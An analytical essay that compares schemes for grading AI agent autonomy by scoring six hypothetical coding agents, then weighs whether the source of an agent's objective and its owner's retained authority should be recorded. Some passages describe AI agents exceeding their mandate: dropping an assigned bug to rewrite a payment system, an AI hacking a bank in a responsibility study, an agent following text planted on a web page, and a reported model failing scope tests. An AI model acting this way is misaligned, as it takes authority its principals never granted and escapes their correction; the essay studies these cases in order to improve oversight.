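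Two purchasing agents at a company could both match the framework's illustrative profile for agents that handle transactions, at L3, with 2 points each for autonomy, memory and data sensitivity and 1 point for everything else. One buys what staff request, while the other decides what the office needs and consults a manager about suppliers. An assessor might give the second agent an extra point for decision scope, which measures an agent's influence on the organisation. Its total would rise from 15 to 16, but it would stay in Tier 2 with the same recommended controls.

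Tier 3 also hides the difference because it covers so many kinds of agent. The framework's examples include both agents that run entire business processes unsupervised and systems that only advise people but handle regulated data. A company whose agent is in Tier 3 knows to watch it closely, but not whether to watch for instructions carried out badly or for work nobody requested.

Liu and colleagues recommend reassessing an agent whenever its capabilities, tools or deployment change, and they acknowledge that a single assessment can't capture gradual drift. For example, if the purchasing agent that takes requests from staff slowly starts putting low prices ahead of what staff asked for, it keeps its tier until somebody notices.

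## Six agents scored under every scheme

Scoring the same agents under several schemes makes it easier to see which schemes' scores depend on who chooses the objective. The six agents below use the same language model and the same tools for reading, editing and running code. Each works on its own copy of a repository, the collection of files that makes up a program, in a sandbox without access to the internet or other computers. The agents differ only in their instructions and permissions.

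1. The owner tells agent 1 to fix one named bug. It works unattended, and her only control is an off switch.
2. The owner tells agent 2 to improve the repository. It picks the problem itself and works unattended.
3. Agent 3 receives no request after set-up. It chooses its own projects and works unattended.
4. Agent 4 also chooses its own projects, but the owner must approve each one before it starts. It then works unattended.
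5. The owner tells agent 5 to fix the named bug, but it may drop the bug for an objective it judges better. It works unattended.
6. The owner tells agent 6 to fix the named bug and must approve every step.

Suppose the bug makes the program charge some customers twice, and all six agents fix it on their first day. Agents 2, 3 and 4 pick it because it is the worst problem they find, and agent 5 picks it because it finds no better task. All six make the same edits and run the same tests, so the difficulty of the work can't explain any difference in their scores.

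### The scores

In the table, "user roles" refers to the levels by Feng and colleagues, "AI's role" to the levels by Morris and colleagues, and "powers" to the ladder by Mitchell and colleagues. The autonomy and goal-complexity scales come from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, and Zeigler's levels follow the description by Adewumi and colleagues. An "or" means that the text doesn't settle the score, and the more likely score comes first.

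| Agent | User roles | AI's role | Powers | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Zeigler's levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: named bug, unattended | L5 | 5 or 2 | Fully autonomous or multi-step | A.4 or A.5 | GC.4 | 2 or 1 |
| 2: "improve the repository", unattended | L5 | 5 or 2 | Fully autonomous or multi-step | A.4 or A.5 | GC.4 or GC.5 | 2 or 3 |
| 3: own projects, unattended | L5 or none | 5 | Fully autonomous or multi-step | A.4 or A.5 | GC.4 or GC.5 | 3 |
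| 4: own projects, each approved | L4, L5 or none | 4 or 5 | Fully autonomous or multi-step | A.3 or A.4 | GC.4 or GC.5 | 3 |
| 5: named bug, may drop it | L5 | 5 or 2 | Fully autonomous or multi-step | A.4 or A.5 | GC.4 or GC.5 | 3 |
| 6: named bug, every step approved | L1 or L4 | 2 or 1 | Fully autonomous or lower | A.1 or A.2 | GC.4 | 2 or 1 |

These scores account for each agent's instructions and permissions. A grader who considered only ability would score all six agents the same in each of the last three columns, because agent 1 runs on the same model that generates agent 3's projects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel see a case for "regular deployment-specific reappraisal", which supports including permissions.

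### Approval of every step

Agents 1 and 6 have the same objective from the same person, but they are four levels apart on the user-role scale. Agent 1 is at L5 because its owner can only switch it off. Agent 6 fits L1 best because that level requires the user to invoke the agent or approve its actions first.

But L1 also requires the user to manage the plan, and agent 6 works out its own steps. Agent 6 could instead be read as an L4 agent with an unusually strict setting, because an L4 agent must let its user customise when it seeks approval, and a cautious user could choose "before every action". This reading is weaker, because an L4 agent should need its user only for blockers and consequential actions, while agent 6 needs its owner's approval before every action.

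Agent 1 fits Level 5, "fully autonomous AI", on the scale of Morris and colleagues. Agent 6 fits Level 2 because it does a substantive part of the work when a human calls on it, though its owner's tight control could also suggest Level 1.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale produces a similar gap. Agent 1 does everything by itself, but only in the sandbox, so A.4 fits. A grader who thinks a switch nobody is watching provides no control could choose A.5. Agent 6 is above A.0 because its owner doesn't dictate the steps. She either oversees all of them directly, as at A.1, or stays engaged and ready to take over, as at A.2.

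All six agents write and run new code, so they fit the description of the powers ladder's top rung. Mitchell and colleagues' stricter definition requires going beyond predefined constraints. A grader who applied it would move agents 1 to 5 down to the multi-step rung, because the same sandbox constrains them all.

Agent 6 is harder to place because it combines the top rung's powers with the bottom rung's supervision. In an appendix to the paper on how each rung affects values such as assistiveness, a human reviews each step at the bottom rung, while a system at the top could make major decisions without human oversight.

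Approval doesn't change the scores in the remaining two columns. Fixing the bug takes the same planning in both cases, and a model at least as capable as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools would be rated GC.4.

Agents 1 and 6 both pursue a set objective, but it is unclear whether they also adapt to changes in their environment, which separates Zeigler's Level 2 from Level 1. Adewumi and colleagues describe an environment as static if only the agent changes it. A private copy of a repository is static, so neither agent meets a change that it didn't cause. The model could presumably adapt to such a change, so Level 2 is likelier than Level 1.

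### Assigned and self-chosen projects

Agents 1 and 3 are the selection pair from the paired-case test. Their more likely scores are the same in every column except Zeigler's, where agent 3 is at Level 3 because it develops its own objectives.

A grader could also separate agents 1 and 3 on Morris and colleagues' scale by relying on the phrase "only when invoked by a human" at Level 2. A human invokes agent 1, and one of the examples at that level is a model that generates code to speed up programming. Nobody invokes agent 3, so this grader would put agent 1 three levels below it.

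The gap would still not measure who chose the objective. Suppose the owner writes a list of ten bugs and a timer starts agent 1 on the next one each morning. Agent 1 would move up to Level 5 because no human invokes it on those mornings, even though the owner chose every bug. Level 2 also suits agent 1 poorly because most of the level's examples show AI helping a person do a task, while agent 1 does the whole job.

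The goal-complexity scale gives the two agents different levels only if the grader is lenient about GC.5. That level requires an agent to generate its own goal structures "in an unbounded way", and agent 3 can choose only projects within one repository. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that AlphaGo can't generate goals outside Go, which suggests that such boundaries count against an agent.

Agent 2's owner chose the objective of improving the repository, and the agent chose to fix the double charging. If it dropped that bug, it would still have a reason to fix another, so fixing the double charging is a subgoal and Zeigler's Level 2 fits. A grader who thinks "improve the repository" is too vague to count as an objective could choose Level 3. Agent 2 could qualify for GC.5 because it has to interpret an underspecified objective, but a strict grader would also require it to generate goals. The other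 columns don't distinguish it from agent 1.

The difference between agents 2 and 3 may depend on one sentence. Agent 3's owner presumably wrote some standing instruction at set-up, even if it was only "you may work on this repository". If she had written "keep this repository in good order", she would have given agent 3 an objective, and it would be much the same as agent 2. Zeigler's levels separate agents 1 and 3 most clearly, but they depend on whether a grader reads the owner's sentence as a permission or an instruction.

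### Whether agent 3 has a user

Agent 3, like the agent that cut an electricity bill unasked, has no user on a strict reading of Feng and colleagues' definition, and therefore has no level. This is awkward because an agent with no user seems as free of user involvement as an agent can be.

The definition's wording gives some support to the looser reading, which treats set-up as the initial request. It mentions a request for the agent's services, which need not be a request for a particular job. On this reading, Agent 3's user could only switch it off, so the agent would be at L5.

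Voyager's place at L5 doesn't settle the matter, because people wrote its broad goal, so it resembles agent 2 more closely than agent 3.

Because a user can be another AI system, a developer could also try to get round the problem by splitting agent 3 into a planner that picks projects and a coder that carries them out. The planner makes the request, so it is the coder's user, and the coder is at L5 if the planner then leaves it alone. But the planner still has no user, so the same problem applies to it.

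The set-up reading is the most practical of these because it gives every agent a level. Under this reading, L5 covers both an agent with a precise assignment and one whose owner assigned it nothing.

### Why agent 4 can rank below agent 1

Agent 4 chooses its objectives and agent 1 doesn't, yet agent 1's more likely score is higher in three columns: L5 against L4 on the user roles, Level 5 against Level 4 on the scale of Morris and colleagues, and A.4 against A.3 for autonomy. Agent 4 scores one level lower in each because its owner has to approve its projects.

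Suppose each agent fixes ten bugs in two weeks. Agent 1's owner sends ten requests, and agent 4's owner sends ten approvals. Agent 1's owner probably did more work, since she had to find and name every bug, while agent 4's owner only had to agree. But the user roles count an approval as involvement and don't count an opening request.

The reversal also appears on a scale from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, which Lassiter and Bent reproduce. It has four levels of "action autonomy":

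- With no action autonomy, the system only makes recommendations.
- With low action autonomy, it suggests an action and proceeds only if a human approves.
- With medium action autonomy, it acts unless a human steps in to stop it.
- With high action autonomy, it acts without human involvement.

Agent 1 has medium autonomy because it has an off switch, or high autonomy if nobody is there to use it. If starting a project counts as an action, agent 4 has low autonomy, the same as agent 6, which needs approval for every edit.

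*Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (2007) describes two views of autonomy that help explain the result. On one view, autonomous agents generate goals from their own motivations. On the other, an agent is more autonomous the less it depends on others. Agent 4 is more autonomous than agent 1 on the first view but less autonomous on the second, at least once agent 1 has its assignment. Zeigler's top level follows the first view, so agent 4 reaches Level 3 and agent 1 gets no higher than Level 2.

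In the other three columns, the reversal depends on how a grader reads the text. For the user roles, it depends on whether set-up makes the owner a user, which also determines agent 3's level. If it does, her later approvals count as involvement and agent 4 is at L4, so a grader who puts agent 3 at L5 because its set-up counts as a request should accept the reversal. If only a request for particular work can make her a user, then either agent 4 has no user, or each approval serves as the request for the project that follows. In the latter case, nobody is involved after the request, and agent 4 ties with agent 1 at L5.

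Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale gives a weaker reversal. Agent 4 fits A.3 if approving a project counts as input to a "critical determination". But then naming the bug counts too, and agent 1 should also be at A.3. If neither counts, both agents are at A.4, which fits the published profile of Waymo, whose passengers choose the destination. The reversal appears only if a grader counts approving the project but not naming the bug. Some graders probably would, because agent 4 visibly stops and waits for approval.

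On Morris and colleagues' scale, agent 4 seems to fit Level 4, where the AI drives the interaction and a human gives guidance. But Morris and colleagues also expect a Level 5 AI to know when to consult humans. Agent 4 consults its owner before every project, while agents 1, 2, 3 and 5 cannot consult anyone, so one could argue that agent 4 fits Level 5 better than they do. However, it consults her because of a fixed rule, which is not quite the same as knowing when to ask. A grader who put agent 1 at Level 2 because a human invoked it would get a completely different order.

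The reversal could affect how a company supervises the two agents. In Liu and colleagues' risk tool, agent 1's L5 rating alone puts it in Tier 3. Agent 4, rated L4, could stay in Tier 2, which has lighter controls, if none of its twelve risk scores reached 3.

Adewumi and colleagues would worry more about agent 3 than about either of these, because it may lack the responsible human oversight they require. Agent 4's approvals should count as oversight if its owner reads the proposals carefully. Agent 3's off switch might also count, because Adewumi and colleagues compare responsible oversight to proposals for meaningful human control of weapons, which include keeping the power to suspend an attack. However, the switch would do little if nobody were watching the agent.

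### Permission to drop the bug

Agents 1 and 5 form the revision pair, and their logs are identical on the first day. Only Zeigler's levels clearly separate them. To replace the bug with an objective it judges better, Agent 5 must be able to develop one, which is the Level 3 ability. Adewumi and colleagues put an AI that modifies its assigned goal at that level.

Their argument also covers changes that nobody permitted, and they cite observations of advanced models modifying their goals. If agent 1 abandoned its assigned bug on the second day and started to rewrite the payment system, it would be doing what only agent 5 was allowed to do, and by this argument it would also belong at Level 3. Readers could then no longer tell from the level which owner had agreed to the change.

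A grader might separate the pair on goal complexity by stretching the GC.5 footnote about reformulating goals to cover an agent that simply prefers another project. The footnote refers to "GC.4 capabilities", which is probably a slip, since it belongs to the GC.5 entry. A grader who took it literally would have no reason to put agent 5 above GC.4.

The user roles, Morris and colleagues' scale, the powers ladder and the autonomy scale each give the two agents the same score on every reading above. At L5, for example, users "cannot provide input nor change the trajectory of agent activity", which restricts both owners equally.

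Agent 5's user-role level would be L4 if it had to ask its owner before dropping the bug, because she would be approving a consequential action. An agent that may change its objective only with permission would therefore rank below both an agent that may change it freely and one that may never change it, which would both be at L5.

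## Arguments for and against scoring the choice of objective

An owner can approve every step an agent takes without approving what the steps are for. Suppose a programming agent may choose its own projects but needs permission for each edit. Over a month, its owner approves forty small changes, such as a log entry, a timestamp and a new column in the staff table. Each looks sensible, but together they make a system that measures how fast every employee works, which she never wanted. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026) describes a similar failure in groups of agents, where each action looks permissible by itself but the combined behaviour can depart from what people authorised.

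This owner does have more control than most, because she sees every edit, can ask what it is for, and can refuse it. But her control depends on her attention, and steps small enough to approve quickly are often too small to reveal an aim. Giving one extra approval for the project itself would take her very little effort.

A single level can hide whether anyone approved the agent's objective. The observer level covers both an agent with a precise assignment and an agent with none. An agent that needs approval for the projects it chooses can even rank below one that can't choose any. The best counterargument is that no single grade can cover everything, and GC.5 already covers too much. This seems to me a good reason to leave the choice of objective out of the level, but it doesn't justify leaving it unrecorded.

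### Who people hold responsible

Another reason to record who chose an objective would be that people hold whoever chose it responsible for the results. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* provides some evidence, because one of its five studies does include an AI that picks its own goal. Participants read that an AI had hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank, causing millions of dollars in losses. Each participant read one of three versions:

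- With low AI agency, a user tells the AI to make money quickly by breaking into accounts at the bank. He sets both the goal and the means.
- With medium AI agency, he only asks it to make money quickly, and the AI decides to hack the bank.
- With high AI agency, he mentions that he wants funds for a political campaign but doesn't give the AI an instruction. The AI infers that money would increase its influence and decides to hack the bank. It sets both the goal and the means.

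The researchers recruited 159 people in the UK and the US through Prolific. They report final groups of 54, 56 and 52, which total 162, so one of these four numbers is presumably wrong. Participants rated the AI and the user separately from 0 to 100 on how much each caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen the outcome. The table gives the average ratings, with effect sizes in brackets. The effect size is the average difference between a participant's ratings of the AI and the user, divided by the standard deviation of that difference.

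| Measure | Low agency: AI / user | Medium agency: AI / user | High agency: AI / user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causality | 62.2 / 82.0 (0.52) | 79.5 / 50.9 (0.69) | 78.1 / 48.0 (0.58) |
| Blame | 47.4 / 86.7 (0.96) | 73.7 / 49.7 (0.48) | 73.2 / 49.4 (0.44) |
| Foreseeability | 51.9 / 81.0 (0.73) | 68.9 / 42.3 (0.66) | 69.3 / 41.3 (0.61) |

Between low and medium agency, the user's causality rating fell by 1.19 standard deviations and the AI's rose by 0.66. Between medium and high agency, when the AI also took over the goal, the ratings hardly changed. Causality ratings differed by 0.09 standard deviations for the user and 0.05 for the AI, and blame ratings differed by about 0.01 for both. None of these differences was statistically significant.

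So participants seem to have cared much more about who decided to hack the bank than about who decided to make money. A follow-up study with the roles reversed supports this reading. In one version, an AI told a man to make money quickly, and he decided to hack the bank. Participants gave the man an average causality rating above 90 and the AI, which had set the goal, one below 30.

Despite these results, the source of a goal could still affect perceived responsibility. The groups were small, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect. For the user's causality rating, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.4 standard deviations to a rise of 0.2. The medium and high versions also differ in more than the source of the goal, since only the AI in the high version seeks influence. Most importantly, the harm in every version came from the means, while making money is a harmless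 goal. If an AI had decided to ruin the bank and done so by lawfully persuading its customers to leave, participants might have cared much more about where the goal came from.

The experiments also can't show whether scoring the choice of objective would help people manage risk. Participants judged responsibility after a disaster that was equally bad in every version, so their ratings don't measure how often agents that choose their own goals cause harm or how hard those agents are to stop. A participant could blame the two AIs equally and still want only one of them barred from access to banks.

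### Schemes designed around a request

One defence of the existing schemes is that nobody designed them to grade objectives. Feng and colleagues wanted to help developers decide what part a user should play in an agent's work, which begins with a request. Dias Ferreira gives this defence some support by observing that something outside the agent still activates most current systems, typically a request, command, event or schedule, however long they then run by themselves. If nearly every agent starts this way, a scheme loses little by taking the request for granted.

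He also expects this to change as personal assistants become permanently active. In his example, an assistant notices three things in quick succession: a critical warning from a system at its user's work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and a health alert because the user hasn't moved for hours. Without being asked, the assistant has to decide which of the three matters, whether to interrupt the user, and whether to do anything at all. Dias Ferreira calls this the activation problem, and a scale that begins with a request can't grade how an agent handles it.

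But an agent that acts without a request hasn't necessarily chosen its own objective. In another of his examples, an assistant hears a colleague ask its user for a revised report by Friday, and the user agrees. The assistant sees that Friday is already full, so it reserves time earlier in the week and drafts an outline of the report, but leaves the sending to the user. No one told the assistant to do this, but everything it does serves a standing commitment to look after the user's obligations. A grade for acting without a request, like a grade for proactivity, would measure initiative but not who chose the objective.

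The defence is reasonable for the schemes' original purposes. It is weaker when people use the same levels for certificates and risk tiers, because a company that reads "L5" on a certificate has no particular reason to know that the scale assumes someone has given the agent a task.

### A fixed mission and changeable goals

A second objection is that goals form a hierarchy, so an assessor has no natural way to pick one level as the objective. Fixing a bug serves the program, the program serves the company, and the company serves its owners. Whether an agent "chose its objective" then depends on which level the assessor picks.

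*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) suggests one place to draw the line, between an agent's mission, the reason it exists, and the goals it must achieve to fulfil that mission. Designers can add or modify goals without changing the mission. A self-driving car has the same mission on a motorway as in a city centre, but it pursues different goals in each. The car must always respect invariant goals, such as avoiding collisions, but it can set aside transient goals, such as parking, once it has achieved them.

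Agents in this design generate some of their own transient goals. When its battery runs low, the car lists goals that could solve the problem, such as recharging at one of two stations or replacing the battery, then picks the most useful one that is feasible and permitted. Few people would say that the car had chosen its own purpose. An assessor could therefore ignore transient goals and ask only whether an agent may change its mission.

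But Sifakis also defines the mission by a set of goals. If some goals can change without changing the mission and others can't, somebody has to decide which are which. His example of a delivery robot shows how this could go wrong. The robot's sensors malfunction, it takes several packages to the wrong places, and the other machines and the human supervisors stop trusting it. It then generates reasonable goals that might restore their trust, such as a diagnostic check or a series of test deliveries. But suppose it keeps adding such goals until it spends most of the week on test deliveries. Each goal served the mission when the robot adopted it, yet the robot now works mainly on restoring trust, and nobody can identify which goal changed its mission.

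The distinction can still be useful even if its boundary is blurred. The factory could write down the mission and list the changes that need a manager's agreement. An assessor could then check the robot's permissions against that document without needing a theory of goals. Trumpler and colleagues similarly leave ownership of the goal with a human at every level. But a mission as broad as helping the factory would allow the robot to do almost anything, as would the earlier instruction to raise profits.

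Sifakis relates autonomy to the range of goals an agent can pursue. By this measure, a car that can overtake and handle junctions is more autonomous than one that only keeps to its lane. People supplied the goals of both cars, so the measure doesn't depend on who chose them.

### The argument from retained authority

The objection I find most persuasive accepts that people can often identify who chose an objective, but denies that this is what matters. Dias Ferreira offers it as part of a theory, without experiments. His argument runs roughly as follows:

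1. An agent acts on a principal's behalf if it has a mandate. This is a record of what the principal has authorised, including the goals, scope, duration, tolerance for risk and constraints. The principal creates the mandate and can revoke it.
2. An agent is delegated if a mandate is in force and autonomous if none is. With *J<sub>t</sub>* as the mandate at time *t*, an autonomous agent is one for which *J<sub>t</sub>* = ∅.
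3. An autonomous agent's goals can come from anywhere. The agent may generate them, its builders may put them in, or somebody may hand over a goal and give up all authority over it. The origin of the goals therefore can't determine whether an agent is autonomous.
4. Ownership can't determine it either. An owner keeps the agent running and can shut it down, while a mandate concerns what the agent may do for somebody. Different parties can hold these powers, as when a vendor runs an agent on a customer's behalf.
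5. What determines it is whether anyone retains authority over the pursuit of the goals.

On this account, a self-driving car is a delegated agent when its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. A delegated agent can also be self-sufficient, as the car is if it needs no help with the driving.

The opposite case is an owner who wrote all of an agent's goals when she created it but kept no authority over how it pursues them. She still owns the agent and may be able to shut it down, but Dias Ferreira classes it as autonomous because nobody has an operative mandate over its behaviour. A score based on who wrote the goals would treat this agent and the car alike, since a human chose both objectives, even though only the car's owner can still have the machine do something else.

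The argument also helps with chains of agents, where the user roles describe only the relationship between an agent and its immediate user. Dias Ferreira requires that authority never grow as one agent delegates to another. If agent *i* delegates to agent *j*, then

*B<sub>j</sub>* ⊆ *B<sub>i→j</sub>*

where *B<sub>j</sub>* is everything *j* may do and *B<sub>i→j</sub>* is everything *i* granted it. If a planner picks software projects for a coder, the coder's permissions must fit within the planner's grant, and the planner's within the owner's. An assessor who follows the grants upwards will reach the owner, even if software wrote every request.

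The responsibility experiments give this view some indirect support, though they measure whom people hold responsible rather than which agents are safe. Another experiment, with 160 participants, added the AI's developer to the low- and medium-agency stories. The developer had either ignored worrying results from security tests or failed to do enough testing. The developer's average causality rating across both versions was 70.9, compared with 63.9 for the AI and 62.0 for the user. The developer hadn't set the goal or chosen the means but could have prevented the hack.

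### An agent whose aims nobody reviews

The argument is harder to apply to an agent that chooses its own projects and works unattended, like agent 3 in the earlier comparison. If the owner's permission at set-up counts as a mandate that she can revoke, the agent is delegated. If she can only switch it off, it is probably autonomous, because Dias Ferreira distinguishes shutting an agent down from revoking its authority. But agent 1, whose owner named the bug it must fix, has the same off switch and would probably be classed the same way.

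Suppose the owner of agent 3 gets a web page where she can cancel any project, and the agent always complies. She now clearly retains authority over what it pursues, so the agent counts as delegated. But she never opens the page, and the agent spends a month speeding up a report that nobody reads while customers keep paying twice. Another owner, with an identical agent, checks the page every morning. Both agents count as delegated because both owners retain the same authority, even though only the second owner uses it.

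Dias Ferreira's theory has other tools for this problem. He recognises that a principal sees only a limited record of what an agent does, and that departures from the mandate may go undetected. He also defines a measure called agency loss. In a simplified notation,

*L* = *V*(*b*<sub>best</sub>) − *V*(*b*<sub>chosen</sub>)

where *V* is the value of a behaviour judged by the mandate, *b*<sub>best</sub> is the best behaviour that the mandate allows, and *b*<sub>chosen</sub> is what the agent did. If fixing the double charging is worth 10 and speeding up the report is worth 1, the loss is 9. The measure correctly counts the wasted month as a failure. To calculate it, however, somebody has to find out what the agent was working on, and the first owner hasn't looked.

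Who chooses the objective matters, even if authority matters more. When an agent picks its own projects, its owner has to find out what it set out to do, which she would at least know if she had assigned the objective. If the agent starts a new project every day and she checks once a month, an unwanted project can run for weeks before she knows to cancel it.

A defender of the argument could answer that an assessor should then score the amount of review. An agent that proposes projects to an attentive owner may well be safer than one that faithfully carries out a reckless owner's instructions. I think this is right, and it counts against treating self-chosen objectives as dangerous in themselves. But the assessor has to specify what people review, or an owner who reads every line of code but never asks about the project would get full marks.

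### Permitted revision and disobedience

Retained authority also distinguishes changes of objective that disobey the owner from those that don't, even when they look identical in an agent's logs. If agents 1 and 5 both dropped their assigned bug to rewrite the payment system, only agent 1 would be disobeying its owner.

Dias Ferreira measures these cases differently. He applies agency loss only to behaviour within an agent's authority and scores anything outside it as a violation. If the rewrite turns out to be a poor choice, agent 5 has caused agency loss, but it did something its owner allowed. Agent 1 has committed a violation even if its owner is delighted with the new payment system.

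Only the principal can amend a mandate, through the same kind of authorisation that created it. An agent may learn to work better within its limits, but Dias Ferreira requires explicit approval before learning can change its authority, the scope of its delegation or its hard constraints. He also requires instructions to come from an authenticated source with authority over the agent. Text on a web page that tells the agent to adopt a new aim is only evidence. If the agent obeys that text, it has departed from its mandate, even though a human wrote the new objective. A score that recorded only whether the objective came from a human or from the agent would not record this departure.

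Permission to revise an objective is part of an agent's design, so a developer can state it in advance and an assessor can record it. Disobedience becomes visible only when somebody tests or uses the agent. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that one reason was that the model didn't meet the company's standard for staying within scope and authorisation. A level that describes an agent's design would not record such behaviour. Two agents with the same permission to revise their objectives could have very different records of exceeding it, so a company choosing between them would need to see those records as well as the level.
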